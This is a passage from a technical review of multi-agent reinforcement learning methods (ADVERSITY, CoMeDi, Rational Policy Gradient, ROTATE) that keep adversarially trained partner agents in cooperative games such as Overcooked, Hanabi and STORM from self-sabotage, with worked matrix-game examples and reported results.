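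2. The algorithm picks a partner for an imagined continuation: the repulser with probability λ, otherwise the agent itself.
3. A belief model guesses the hidden cards. If the partner is the repulser, the model assumes that the repulser took all the earlier actions. Otherwise it assumes that an earlier version of the agent took them.
4. The algorithm applies the agent's action to this imagined game, lets the chosen partner reply, and adds up the two rewards. It reverses their sign if the partner is the repulser.
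5. The agent learns from this result plus its estimate of later rewards, and the real game moves on by one turn.

The same history can now continue with either kind of partner. With λ = 0.25, the starting value, the agent loses three times as much from throwing away a life in continuations with itself as it gains in continuations with the repulser. A hint that the agent understands and the repulser misreads still benefits the agent, because it lowers the reward only in continuations with the repulser.

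Cui and colleagues train seven versions of the agent in a hierarchy. The lowest treats earlier actions as random, so it can rely only on what a hint literally reveals. Each higher version interprets earlier actions as if the version below it had taken them. This discourages arbitrary codes. λ falls by 0.08 at each level until it reaches zero. The table gives the range of averages over the four repulsers, but for lives lost Cui and colleagues report only a single average.

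| | Baseline | ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|
| Score in self-play | 23.8 to 23.9 | 23.9 to 24.2 |
| Score with the repulser | 0.0 | 1.9 to 9.1 |
| Score between agents from separate runs against the same repulser | 0.6 to 6.2 | 8.3 to 24.1 |
| Knowingly unplayable cards per game with the repulser | 1.1 to 2.4 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Lives lost through the agent's own plays | 2.67 | 1.42 |

Sabotage fell to the ordinary rate of mistakes, and the agent now accounts for about half of the lives lost instead of nearly all of them. But the method produces less incompatibility. One of the three agents trained to differ from the off-belief repulser scored 20 with it, so in that run the method hardly produced a different convention. The method also takes a lot of compute.

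Belief reinterpretation depends on hidden information. In Overcooked, both chefs see the whole kitchen, so there is nothing to reinterpret, as Sarkar and colleagues note. If the plate has not moved, no guess about hidden facts can make the partner seem cooperative.

### Continuing from a stranger's game

Sarkar and colleagues' own method, CoMeDi (Cross-play optimized, Mixed-play enforced Diversity), mixes up the situations instead. It adds teams to the pool one at a time. A new team plays three kinds of game:

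- in self-play, it learns to raise its return;
- in cross-play with the most compatible existing team, it learns to lower it;
- in mixed-play, the algorithm picks a random time step and, until then, draws each player's actions at random from self-play or cross-play. The new team then plays with itself to the end and learns to raise its return over that last part only.

The third kind of game makes a failed handshake ambiguous. If the plate has not moved, the chef might play the rest of the game with its own teammate, and ruining the kitchen would then lower its score.

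Sarkar and colleagues tested this on the Balance Beam, a line of five positions on which two players must move at every step and score when they land on the same spot. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. They trained a second team to differ from a first, with different weights β on mixed-play:

| β | Self-play | Cross-play with first team | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
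|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed-play, the new team sometimes jumped off the line on purpose, and its handshakes lowered its score even in self-play. A mixed-play weight of 0.5 gave perfect self-play and no jumping. At a weight of 1, the team often just repeated the first team's strategy, so too much mixed-play reduces the diversity the pool is meant to provide. In a study with 25 users in Coordination Ring, agents trained on CoMeDi's pool averaged 3.68, against 2.48 for agents whose pool came from cross-play minimisation alone.

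The five-round game shows why the weight matters. Suppose an agent has just seen a wrong opening move, and its partner would adapt from here, whether that partner is a stranger or its own teammate. Cooperating is then worth 4 more points, and sabotaging by playing S is worth −1. If training reaches this situation with weight m through mixed-play and weight x through cross-play, cooperating contributes 4m − 4x to the objective and sabotage contributes x − m. Sabotage therefore scores higher whenever x is larger than m, because mixed-play offsets the reward for sabotage but doesn't remove it.

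CoMeDi needs fresh self-play, cross-play and mixed-play games throughout training, and the total number of games grows faster than the pool. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) replaces most of these games with simulated ones. The method stores states reached in real self-play and cross-play games. The new team plays simulated games with itself from both kinds of stored state and learns to raise its return. It also plays simulated games with existing teams from the stored cross-play states and learns to lower the return in those games. Mixed-play becomes unnecessary because the team now practises with itself in situations that arise only in play with other teams, so sabotage there would lower its self-play return.

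This version, XPM-Sim (XPM stands for cross-play minimisation), requires a simulator. A second version, XPM-WM, learns a model of the environment's dynamics while training the first team and keeps updating it for later teams. Loo and colleagues report that in Overcooked the simulated games prevented self-sabotage and the pools were about as diverse as those of earlier methods. They also report that the number of real environment steps grew only in proportion to pool size.

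### A game with only one observation

ADVERSITY and CoMeDi both try to keep the agent from knowing whom it is playing with. Lauffer and colleagues object that sabotage does not require such knowledge, and give this shared-reward game:

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent plays A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Ego agent plays B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Without column D, the best pool of two teams would be A with C and B with E. Both teams score 1 in self-play and 0 in cross-play. With column D, the partner in the first team can switch from C to D, which lowers its self-play score to 0.9 and its score with the second team's ego agent from 0 to −1. If the objective gives cross-play a weight of α, the switch loses 0.1 for the lower self-play score and gains α for the lower cross-play score. It therefore raises the objective whenever α is above 0.1, even though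 D scores worse than C against either ego action.

The game lasts one round and both players always see the same thing, so self-play and cross-play observations have no differences to remove. Mixed-play in a one-round game amounts to more self-play. It raises the penalty for the switch to 0.1 × (1 + β), so when α = 1, the weight β would have to exceed 9 to prevent the switch.

This is a successful argument against treating these methods as general cures for self-sabotage. But the self-sabotage again leaves the ego agent's learning intact. Against D, the ego agent gets 0.9 from A and −1 from B, which is a stronger signal than it gets from C.

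The experimental evidence is more worrying. Lauffer and colleagues ran CoMeDi in a version of the coin-collecting game that penalizes both players 0.1 for each step either one spends on a certain corner square. In cross-play, the CoMeDi agents learned to incur this penalty on purpose, and in Cramped Room they stood in front of the plates. These results conflict with the better ones from the Balance Beam. This may be because mixed-play only offsets the reward for sabotage, so a mixed-play weight that is sufficient in one game may be too small in another.

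### Regret that no policy can remove

Even with honest partners, training on regret can get stuck. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two kinds of maze. In a T-maze, the goal is at the end of either the left or the right arm, and the agent cannot see which. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and choosing the wrong arm gives −1, so an agent that guesses averages 0 and has a regret of 1. An ordinary maze gives a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the agent's regret there is at most 0.9.

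An adversary that maximises regret ends up presenting only the two T-mazes, each half the time. The agent cannot improve on these, because their regret is irreducible, and it gets no practice on the ordinary mazes, which it could learn to solve. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. An agent that guesses in T-mazes and performs badly in all the others still satisfies the minimax-regret criterion, since its worst-case regret is 1, the lowest any policy can achieve. Its learning has stopped, but it is not in a degenerate equilibrium, because its average return is well above the minimum of −1.

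The five-round game has the same problem if the adversary can choose between steady and trigger partners, each in an H and a T version. The table gives the regret of two ego policies that both open at random:

| Ego policy after the opening move | With steady partners | With trigger partners |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats its own opening move | 2.5 | 3 |
| Copies the partner's last move | 0.5 | 3 |

Every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 3 with the trigger partners, so the adversary keeps choosing them, and the ego agent may never learn to copy. ROTATE samples the ego agent's training partners uniformly from all partners generated so far, partly because Wang and colleagues expected that concentrating on the worst cases would cause this kind of stagnation.

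Beukman and colleagues address this by solving a series of games. The first is the ordinary minimax-regret game. In the next, the agent keeps its behaviour in every history that can arise on the levels the adversary has already used, but can improve everywhere else, and the adversary can choose only from the remaining levels. They repeat this until the adversary has used every level. They prove that each round keeps the original worst-case guarantee, leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged, and never increases the worst-case regret on the remaining levels. In the maze example, the agent keeps guessing in T-mazes but can learn ordinary mazes in the second round, because ordinary mazes look different.

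Their algorithm, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), implements this directly. It kept learning in experiments where standard regret training stagnated. However, Beukman and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and say that continuing until the adversary has sampled every level is infeasible in practice.

Partners are harder than mazes because an unfamiliar partner gives no sign of its type before the first move. Suppose the ego agent in the five-round game has learned to repeat its opening move. After a mismatch in round 1, a steady partner and a trigger partner have behaved identically, so the refinement has to leave the ego agent's choice in round 2 unchanged. The history becomes new only when a steady partner does not play S in round 2, and the ego agent can learn to copy from round 3 on. Its average with steady partners then rises from 2.5 to 4, and its regret falls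 from 2.5 to 1. An agent that had copied from the start would have a regret of 0.5.

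## Requiring the partner to be rational

Regret training changes the adversary's objective. A trainer can instead keep the original objective, a low return for the ego agent, and restrict the policies the adversary may use. Lauffer and colleagues do this in rationality-preserving policy optimisation (RPO). If O(π, σ) is the adversary's objective, its problem becomes:

maximise O(π, σ) over σ, where σ must be a best response to some ego policy π′.

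A partner is rational if it is a best response to some policy π′, which can differ from the ego agent's actual policy π. If the adversary had to be a best response to π itself, it would have to cooperate as well as it could and would expose no weaknesses in π. Under this definition, a chef that walks anticlockwise round Coordination Ring is rational, because walking anticlockwise is the best response to another chef that does the same.

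In the three-column game, suppose the other player plays A with probability p′. C then yields p′, D yields 1 − p′ and E yields −1, so E is never a best response. C is best when p′ > 1/2, D is best when p′ < 1/2, and every mixture of the two is equally good when p′ = 1/2. The adversary can therefore use any mixture of C and D, but not E. If the ego agent always plays A, the adversary picks D, and the ego agent learns to play B more often. In the only equilibrium, the ego agent plays A and B with equal probability, which guarantees it an expected payoff of 1/2 against every rational partner.

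The constraint also excludes D in the game that Lauffer and colleagues used against CoMeDi, since D scores worse than C against both ego actions. It has no effect in a zero-sum game, because an adversary that minimises the ego agent's return also maximises its own, and so is already a best response to that agent.

Requiring rationality can also exclude useful practice. In the game where C and D yield 0.9 for a match and E always yields 1, only E is rational. When Lauffer and colleagues applied their method to this game, the adversary played E, and the ego agent got 1 whatever it did. An ego agent trained this way has no reason to mix A and B, so it could be in the wrong row against a partner that overlooked E and played C or D.

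### Learning through a manipulator

Checking the constraint directly would require searching the ego policies for one that justifies each candidate partner. Rational Policy Gradient (RPG), Lauffer and colleagues' training algorithm, avoids this search. It pairs each agent that has an adversarial objective with a second agent, called a manipulator, which takes the other player's place in a separate copy of the game. The original agent, called the base agent, learns to maximise the shared reward with its manipulator. The manipulator takes over the adversarial objective, which it can affect only by changing the behaviour that the base agent learns to respond to. An ego agent that only maximises its own return needs no manipulator. RPG discards the manipulators after training and keeps the base agents.

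The manipulator has to take account of how the base agent learns. If θ stands for the base agent's parameters and φ for the manipulator's, one learning step of size α takes the base agent to

θ′ = θ + α∇U(θ, φ),

where the gradient is with respect to θ. The manipulator then adjusts φ to improve the adversarial objective at θ′. It can do so because θ′ depends on φ: a base agent learns different things from different practice partners. Choosing behaviour for its effect on another agent's learning is called opponent shaping, a technique that Lauffer and colleagues take from work by Foerster and colleagues (2017).

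One step of the three-column game shows how this works. Suppose the ego agent plays A with probability 0.9, the adversary plays C, D and E with equal probability, and the adversary's manipulator plays A with probability m. In games with the manipulator, the adversary's three actions yield m, 1 − m and −1, which average zero. If the adversary's policy is a softmax, in which each action has an adjustable weight on a logarithmic scale, a learning step changes the weights as follows:

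| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change in the adversary's weight** | αm/3 | α(1 − m)/3 | −α/3 |
| **Ego agent's return against this action** | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1 |

E becomes less likely whatever the manipulator does. The manipulator controls only how the increase is divided between C and D. For a small step, the ego agent's return changes by

(α/9) × (1.1 + 0.8m).

The manipulator's objective favours the smallest increase, so m falls and the manipulator plays B more often. The adversary then learns D, the rational action that the ego agent handles worst.

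A full update has these steps:

1. The algorithm copies the current base agents.
2. The copies take one or more learning steps with the manipulators. This is the lookahead.
3. The updated copies play the games that the adversarial objective refers to.
4. Each manipulator moves along the gradient of that objective, calculated back through all the lookahead steps.
5. The real base agents take one ordinary learning step with the manipulators.

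A longer lookahead can stop the players from chasing each other. In the three-column game, an adversary that moves to D pushes the ego agent to B, which then draws the adversary to C, and so on. With enough steps, the manipulator's calculation includes the ego agent's reply. Lauffer and colleagues tried one to four steps in this game, and the longer lookaheads led to an equal mixture of A and B. In rock-paper-scissors, they needed more than about eight steps.

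In larger games the algorithm must estimate these gradients from sampled play. The usual policy gradient estimator is correct only for first derivatives, but the manipulator needs the derivative of a learning step that is itself a gradient, so Lauffer and colleagues use Loaded DiCE, an existing estimator that also handles higher derivatives. They often had to give manipulators much higher learning rates than base agents, 80 times higher in their coin-collecting game.

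A base agent trained only with its manipulator may behave erratically with anyone else, and a manipulator could lower the ego agent's return just by exploiting this. Lauffer and colleagues therefore add partner-play regularisation, in which each base agent also learns to maximise the shared reward in some games with the agents it will meet in the adversarial objective. These games carry a small weight ε in its training. Values of 0.05 to 0.1 worked better for finding diverse policies, and 0.1 to 0.2 for making agents robust. If ε is too large, the manipulator loses its influence.

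### Diversity in Cramped Room

Lauffer and colleagues apply RPG to several existing methods:

| Variant | Agents trained, apart from manipulators | What the manipulators' objective rewards |
|---|---|---|
| AT-RPG (adversarial training) | Ego agent and adversary | A low return for the ego agent |
| PAIRED-RPG | Ego agent, antagonist and adversary | A large gap between the antagonist's return and the ego agent's |
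| AD-RPG (adversarial diversity) | A pool of agents, all at once | High returns in self-play and low returns in cross-play |
| AP-RPG (an attack) | Adversary only | A low return for a fixed ego agent |
| PAIRED-A-RPG (an attack) | Antagonist and adversary | A large gap between the antagonist's return and a fixed ego agent's |

For diversity, they compared AD-RPG in Cramped Room with ordinary adversarial diversity and with CoMeDi:

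| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| AD-RPG | 240 | 240 |

The results in the first two rows came from both methods' agents blocking the plate dispenser in cross-play, not from the methods finding incompatible ways of making soup. AD-RPG agents also had an incentive to be incompatible, but they worked together without any loss. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that Cramped Room has very little genuine diversity, and that only agents with an incentive to sabotage will score low there in cross-play.

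The agents that scored 240 in the last row had some practice with one another, because partner-play trains members of an AD-RPG pool together for the shared reward, with a weight of 0.1 in the kitchens. This may have taught them to cope with differences that would have hindered agents trained separately.

The coin-collecting game STORM offers more room for diversity. Two agents pick up green and red coins in a grid world. When they meet and interact, the game draws one coin from each agent's collection, and both agents receive 1 if the colours match. AD-RPG's manipulators led one agent to collect green coins and the other red. Cross-play returns fell, but never to zero, because the agents responded to the mismatch by picking up a coin of the other's colour, which earned them part of the reward. CoMeDi drove cross-play returns to zero. In the version with a penalty square, CoMeDi's agents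 incurred the penalty on purpose, while AD-RPG's agents avoided it.

### How much coordination Overcooked needs

Earlier work supports the view that these kitchens need little prior agreement. *Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) treats two partner policies as strategically equivalent if they have exactly the same best responses. An ego agent does not need to tell such partners apart, so the number of equivalence classes measures how much the agent must know about its partner to play optimally.

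They computed the classes exactly, which restricted them to short tasks in small kitchens:

| Kitchen | Task | Time steps | Classes | What separates the classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked In | Put an onion in the pot exactly one step after a tomato | 7 | 2 | Who fetches which ingredient |
| Locked In, with the pot blocking the chefs' view | The same | 7 | 6 | Who fetches which ingredient, and when the tomato goes in |
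| Schelling | Put two onions in the pots | 8 | 2 | Who uses the central tile first |
| Coordination Ring | Put an onion and a tomato in the same pot | 11 | 1 | Nothing |

In Coordination Ring, the chefs can choose different ingredients, pots and ways round the central counter, but all these choices fall into one class. A chef can watch its partner and respond in time, so the two don't need to agree on a plan in advance. They do need to agree when both must choose between incompatible plans at the same moment. Lauffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such moments are rare in Overcooked, which would explain why agents trained without any human data work fairly well with people.

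The 2023 result need not conflict with the finding that Ruhdorfer and colleagues' agents kept only 23 per cent of their return with unfamiliar partners in Coordination Ring. It concerns only what an optimal policy needs to know, and a policy that adapts to its partner can exist without self-play ever finding it. The 2023 result also covers a much shorter task. Its partner classes for Schelling and Coordination Ring include only partners at a trembling-hand equilibrium, where each player's choices must still make sense if everyone sometimes errs, so they exclude both unskilled chefs and saboteurs.

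Pairing agents from separate training runs better tests whether AD-RPG finds policies that adapt. Lauffer and colleagues trained five pools with AD-RPG, five with ordinary adversarial diversity, and ten self-play agents, half of them with a larger bonus for randomness. They then paired all the agents in four kitchens, with 1,000 games for each pair.

In Forced Coordination, the two groups of self-play agents were completely incompatible. AD-RPG agents did nearly perfectly with any partner when their job was to pick up the onions the partner passed, while other agents could handle only one way of passing them. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, self-play agents scored very low with agents from other self-play runs, while AD-RPG agents scored much higher with agents from other AD-RPG runs. The results were closer in two reduced versions of Hanabi, where self-play with the larger randomness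 bonus also did well.

These results show that AD-RPG agents can handle more conventions than self-play agents can. The partners were all artificial and came from only a few training methods, so the scores are weaker evidence of how the agents would do with people.

### Rational attacks

A trainer can also use a rational adversary to look for weaknesses in a trained agent. In Cramped Room, AP-RPG attacked a self-play agent that scored 240 with its own partner. A plain adversary reduces such an agent's score to zero by blocking the plates, which reveals nothing about the agent. The rational adversary reduced the score to 4.6 by walking anticlockwise. The self-play agent had only learned to move round its partner clockwise, so each waited for the other to move.

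This is a real weakness, because a good partner could behave the same way. It also shows that a brittle agent can still fail in a kitchen that requires little prior agreement. However, Lauffer and colleagues report in an earlier version of their paper that the attack found weaknesses in only two of five runs, with scores of 4.6 and 15.1.

They ran a larger set of attacks in a version of STORM in which the agents cannot see each other's position. The table gives each agent's average reward at the end of training and under three attacks:

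| Ego agent trained by | End of training | Plain adversary | PAIRED-A-RPG | AP-RPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| AD-RPG | 0.98 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| PAIRED-RPG | 0.93 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| AT-RPG | 0.65 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial diversity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the two rational attacks, the plain adversary cannot distinguish a robust agent from a fragile one, because it collects no coins and so reduces every agent's score to zero. PAIRED-RPG and AT-RPG agents held up well against both rational attacks. The agents in the last two rows had learned too little for either attack to lower their scores.

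The self-play agent still scored 0.96 under attack by AP-RPG, but PAIRED-A-RPG cut its score to 0.16. Both methods search for a rational adversary, so the one PAIRED-A-RPG found was also available to AP-RPG and would have served its objective far better. AP-RPG's search therefore missed a much stronger attack, which means that a high score under a rational attack is weak evidence that an agent is robust.

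The AT-RPG agent even scored higher under attack than at the end of its training, so neither attack was as hard on it as the adversary it had trained with. There is another reason to think the attacks missed something. Suppose a fraction g of an ego agent's coins are green. It matches a partner that holds only green coins with probability g and one that holds only red coins with probability 1 − g. Both partners are rational, and unless the ego agent can adapt, one of them must keep its score to 0.5 or less. Scores of 0.72 to 0.88 mean either that the agents were inferring their partner's colour, perhaps from the coins that disappeared, or that the attacks overlooked worse partners.

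AD-RPG's drop to 0.25 fits with its success in the kitchens. Its agents do well by watching their partners and adjusting, which is much harder when they cannot see where the partner is.

The extra agents and gradients make RPG slower. Ordinary adversarial diversity took about twice as long as self-play, and AD-RPG took about three times as long as adversarial diversity, or roughly six times as long as self-play. The overhead grows in proportion to the number of agents and does not depend on the size of the game. The gradient estimates are also noisy, so training needs large batches. Lauffer and colleagues ran each experiment on a single graphics processor, taking between a minute and 24 hours. They have not proved that RPG converges to rational policies.

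### When the ego agent can also block

E is irrational in the three-column game only because the ego agent has no blocking action of its own. The following argument is derived from Lauffer and colleagues' definition and is not a published result. Suppose the ego agent has a policy β that enforces the minimum m, so that U(β, σ) = m for every partner policy σ. Every partner policy is then a best response to β, because all of them do equally well against it. All partner policies are therefore rational, including those that block, so the rationality constraint doesn't exclude any of them.

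A single round of the H-T-S game is enough to show this:

| | Partner plays H | Partner plays T | Partner plays S |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent plays H** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Ego agent plays T** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Ego agent plays S** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first two rows are the three-column game relabelled, and only the third row is new. If the ego agent always plays S, its partner gets −1 from any action, so S is as good a response for the partner as H or T. The constraint therefore allows the partner to play S, and an adversary that minimises the ego agent's return will do so. Every ego policy then earns −1, so the degenerate equilibrium reappears.

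Many shared-reward games give both players this power. In Forced Coordination, an idle partner is a best response to an idle ego agent. In STORM, either player can hold the reward at zero by collecting no coins. The constraint as written therefore excludes no partner in these two games, where Lauffer and colleagues report good results, so something else must have kept their agents from sabotage.

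The closest published criticism is a remark by Wang and colleagues that a partner can be a best response to one policy and still sabotage in states that policy never reaches. For example, the trigger partner in their five-round game is rational because it is a best response to an ego agent that always plays H, which never triggers the sabotage. The rationality requirement allows such partners even when the ego agent cannot block.

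### Why the trained agents may have avoided sabotage

RPG trains a base agent by following a gradient from an initial policy, not by choosing freely among all the policies that satisfy the constraint. The gradient can push the agent away from sabotage but not towards it. Suppose the manipulator in the H-T-S game plays H, T and S with probabilities h, t and s. For the adversary, H then yields 2h + t more than S, and T yields h + 2t more than S. Neither difference can be negative, so S never yields more than H or T in training with the manipulator.

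The manipulator can make both differences zero, however, by always playing S. It even has a reason to. Take an adversary that plays all three actions equally often and an ego agent that plays H with probability 0.9 and T with probability 0.1. A small learning step by the adversary raises the ego agent's return by

(α/9) × (1.9h + 1.1t).

The manipulator's objective is to keep this increase small, and the increase is zero if the manipulator always plays S. The adversary would then stop learning and keep sabotaging one game in three. The manipulator could not do this in the three-column game, because none of its actions made E as good as C or D.

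Something like this may have happened in practice. In the earlier version of their paper, Lauffer and colleagues mention that badly chosen training settings could make a manipulator's policy collapse and earn very little reward. A manipulator that had learned to block would also earn very little, but they do not say what caused the collapse.

Much of the effect probably comes from partner-play. With a weight of ε = 0.1 on games with the ego agent, the adversary still has a reason to drop S when its manipulator blocks, because H then yields 0.19 more than S and T yields 0.11 more. It would therefore move towards H, which suits the ego agent. To steer it to T instead, the manipulator has to play T more often than H, by a margin of at least 0.09, so it cannot block all the time.

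Partner-play in effect imposes the stricter constraint that the adversary must be a best response to a mixture in which the ego agent has weight ε. S cannot meet this constraint if the ego agent sometimes plays H or T. The constraint also discourages conditional sabotage, because the adversary now loses reward if it ruins games with the ego agent after an opening that its manipulator never makes.

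AD-RPG has a further safeguard because its objective rewards high returns in self-play and gives cross-play a weight of only 0.25. If a manipulator blocked, its base agent could learn only from partner-play, and the loss in self-play could easily outweigh any gain from incompatibility.

Lauffer and colleagues' experiments cannot separate these effects from the effect of the constraint. They set the partner-play weight to 0.15 in STORM, 0.1 in the kitchens and Hanabi, and zero only in the matrix games, and none of their shared-reward matrices allows both players to enforce the minimum. Running AT-RPG on the H-T-S matrix with and without partner-play would test this and take little compute.

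### Best responses to a fully mixed policy

One way to repair the definition itself, drawn from game theory, is to require the partner to be a best response to some fully mixed ego policy, meaning one that gives every action positive probability in every situation. In the H-T-S matrix, h and t are then both above zero, so H always beats S and the constraint excludes S. The adversary is left with H, T and their mixtures, and the ego agent again learns to mix H and T equally.

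David Pearce's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984) gives an equivalent test for finite two-player games. A strategy is a best response to some fully mixed strategy exactly when no other strategy, pure or mixed, weakly dominates it by never doing worse and sometimes doing better. In the matrix above, H weakly dominates S because H does better against H and T and equally badly against S. Lauffer and colleagues' original constraint excludes only strategies that do strictly worse than some alternative against every opposing strategy.

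The repair also deals with the trigger partner. A fully mixed ego policy sometimes opens with T, so the partner's next move affects its payoff, and S is then a mistake because H offers some chance of another point. RPG already comes close to meeting this condition because a softmax manipulator never gives any action a probability of exactly zero. But the advantage of H over S may be tiny. If the manipulator plays H and T each only once in a thousand rounds, H is worth 0.003 more than S, and an agent that learns from sampled games may not detect the difference.

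Even an exact version of the repair fails if sabotage has any small advantage. Suppose each player loses 0.9 instead of 1 when both play S. S is then the partner's best response to an ego agent that plays S and only occasionally tries H or T, so an adversary that always plays S is rational even under the stricter definition. Against it, the ego agent gets −1 from H or T and −0.9 from S, so it can only learn to sabotage the game too.

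Giving the chefs a small penalty for each move would create the same problem. In Forced Coordination, a chef whose colleague hardly ever works does best to stand still and avoid the penalty. Both definitions count that chef as rational because they let any ego policy, even a useless one, justify its behavior. Neither requires that at least one ego policy be able to make soup with that chef.

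## Requiring the partner to be competent

An idle chef in Forced Coordination counts as rational, although no policy can deliver a soup with that chef as a partner. A trainer can exclude such partners by requiring competence instead of rationality, which means that at least one ego policy must reach a return of K with the partner. The idle chef fails this test for every K above zero. Wang and colleagues base their training method, ROTATE, on this requirement.

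Requiring the partner to be competent rules out degenerate equilibria if K is greater than m + ε. In a degenerate equilibrium, every ego policy earns at most m + ε with the partner, but with a competent partner at least one policy earns K. This holds even if the ego agent can also block, because competence depends only on the ego policy that does best. The agent may still have trouble finding that policy. For example, a chef that cooperated only after its colleague made fifty particular moves in order would be competent, but an agent that learns by trial and error would probably never find the sequence.

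### Training the ego agent and its partners in turn

ROTATE repeats four steps, 20 or 30 times depending on the task:

1. The algorithm freezes the ego agent.
2. It trains a new partner from scratch to raise the frozen agent's regret. A best-response agent trains alongside the partner for the ordinary shared reward, and its return serves as an estimate of the best return possible.
3. It adds the partner to a buffer that holds every partner produced so far.
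4. It trains the ego agent for the shared reward, picking partners from the buffer with equal probability.

*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, contrasts this approach with two-stage methods, which build a fixed pool of partners before the ego agent starts training. Each ROTATE partner targets the ego agent's weaknesses at that point in training. The buffer is meant to prevent forgetting. Without it, a chef might forget how to work with a clockwise partner while training with an anticlockwise one, and the two agents could keep cycling through the same conventions. Wang and colleagues found that removing the buffer lowered returns with unfamiliar partners in every task except Asymmetric Advantages.

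### Paying the partner to be competent

Earlier work describes conditional sabotage as something a trained partner does when it recognises a stranger. Wang and colleagues treat sabotage as a property of the training objective. An objective can lead to sabotage if maximising it does not require the partner to be competent. Regret is such an objective. In the 5-5-1-0 matrix, Y causes at least as much regret as X, although the highest possible return is 1 under Y and 5 under X.

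The simplest repair pays the partner for competence too. The partner then maximises

regret + λ × best possible return.

Theorem 1 gives the weight λ needed for a chosen level of competence. Let Rmax be the best return possible with any partner, and Rmin the lowest return to which any partner can hold the current ego agent. For any K from Rmin up to, but not including, Rmax, a partner that maximises the objective has competence of at least K if

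λ ≥ (K − Rmin)/(Rmax − K).

The proof is short. Let V be the best return possible with the partner that training selects. Regret is never negative, so a fully competent partner would score at least λRmax on the objective, and the selected partner must score at least as much. Its regret is at most V − Rmin, which gives

(V − Rmin) + λV ≥ λRmax, and so V ≥ (λRmax + Rmin)/(λ + 1).

Requiring the last expression to be at least K gives the condition on λ. In a kitchen where a partner can hold the ego agent's return to zero, a weight of 1 guarantees half of the best return, a weight of 4 guarantees 80 per cent and a weight of 9 guarantees 90 per cent, but no finite weight guarantees all of it.

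In the 5-5-1-0 matrix, with an ego agent that plays A with probability p, the partner compares these scores:

| Partner's action | Regret | Best possible return | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 5 | 5λ |
| Y | 1 − p | 1 | 1 − p + λ |

X becomes preferable to Y once λ exceeds (1 − p)/4, so a weight just above 0.25 is enough even if the ego agent always plays B. The theorem gives the same threshold for K = 1, because Rmax is 5 and Rmin is p. To guarantee a competence of 3 against an ego agent that always plays B, it requires a weight of 1.5, six times what is necessary in this game, because the theorem has to cover every game. However, excluding Y leaves the ego agent with no reason to learn that A is better against Y, because it earns 5 from either action with X.

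### The chef that stops when approached

A partner can satisfy Theorem 1 and still sabotage the ego agent. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot chef that stops when its teammate approaches. A teammate that keeps its distance can earn a good return, so the robot is competent from the starting state. But an ego agent that walks up to the robot is left with a stationary partner and can learn little about how to cook with it.

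The trigger partner in the five-round H-T-S game shows why raising λ does not help. It and the steady partner both allow the full 5 points, so the competence term adds 5λ to each score. With an ego agent that opens at random and then copies, the trigger partner causes a regret of 3 and the steady partner 0.5, so the trigger partner scores higher whatever λ is. Apart from scale, the objective is adversarial diversity with a weight of 1/(1 + λ) on cross-play, which explains why conditional sabotage survives.

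ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence from states throughout the game. The partner maximises the sum of three terms:

- the average regret from states that the ego agent reaches with the partner, plus the average regret from states that the best-response agent reaches with it;
- λ₁ times the best possible return, averaged over the ego agent's states;
- λ₂ times the best possible return, averaged over the best-response agent's states.

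The λ₁ term penalizes conditional sabotage. If the robot has stopped because the ego agent came near, the best-response agent has to continue from that state, and the resulting low return reduces the robot's objective.

The size of the effect can be worked out for the five-round game. Suppose the starting points come evenly from the five rounds, and a game that has already ended counts as 0. The averages for the two partners are then:

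| | Steady partner | Trigger partner |
|---|---|---|
| Regret from the ego agent's states | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Regret from the best-response agent's states | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Best possible return from the ego agent's states | 3 | 1.9 |
| Best possible return from the best-response agent's states | 3 | 3 |

The steady partner scores 0.2 + 3λ₁ + 3λ₂ and the trigger partner scores 1.2 + 1.9λ₁ + 3λ₂, so the steady partner scores higher when λ₁ exceeds about 0.9. Measuring regret in every state is not enough by itself, since the trigger partner scores higher when both weights are zero. λ₂ does not affect the comparison because the best-response agent never sets off the trigger.

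### Sampling the states

To estimate these averages, ROTATE collects four kinds of game. In the first two, the partner plays from the start with either the ego agent or the best-response agent. For the other two, the algorithm samples states from those games and restarts play there with the other agent, so the best-response agent continues from states the ego agent reached, and vice versa. If the simulator cannot restart from an arbitrary state, the trainer can let the ego agent play up to a random time step and then swap in the best-response agent.

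When one agent plays a game from start to finish, the state at every time step is a starting state, and each later step belongs to the continuation from every earlier one. ROTATE therefore weights each step by its position in the game. In a kitchen game of 400 steps, the last step counts 400 times as much as the first. A restarted game has only one starting state, so each of its steps counts once.

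ROTATE restarts games from positions that the ego agent has reached, unlike CoMeDi's mixed-play. When Wang and colleagues used mixed-play positions in ROTATE instead, returns fell in every task except Asymmetric Advantages.

Theorem 2 extends the competence guarantee to these states. Write Λ for λ₁ + λ₂. The partner's best possible return, averaged with weight (λ₁ + 1)/(Λ + 2) on the ego agent's states and (λ₂ + 1)/(Λ + 2) on the best-response agent's states, is at least

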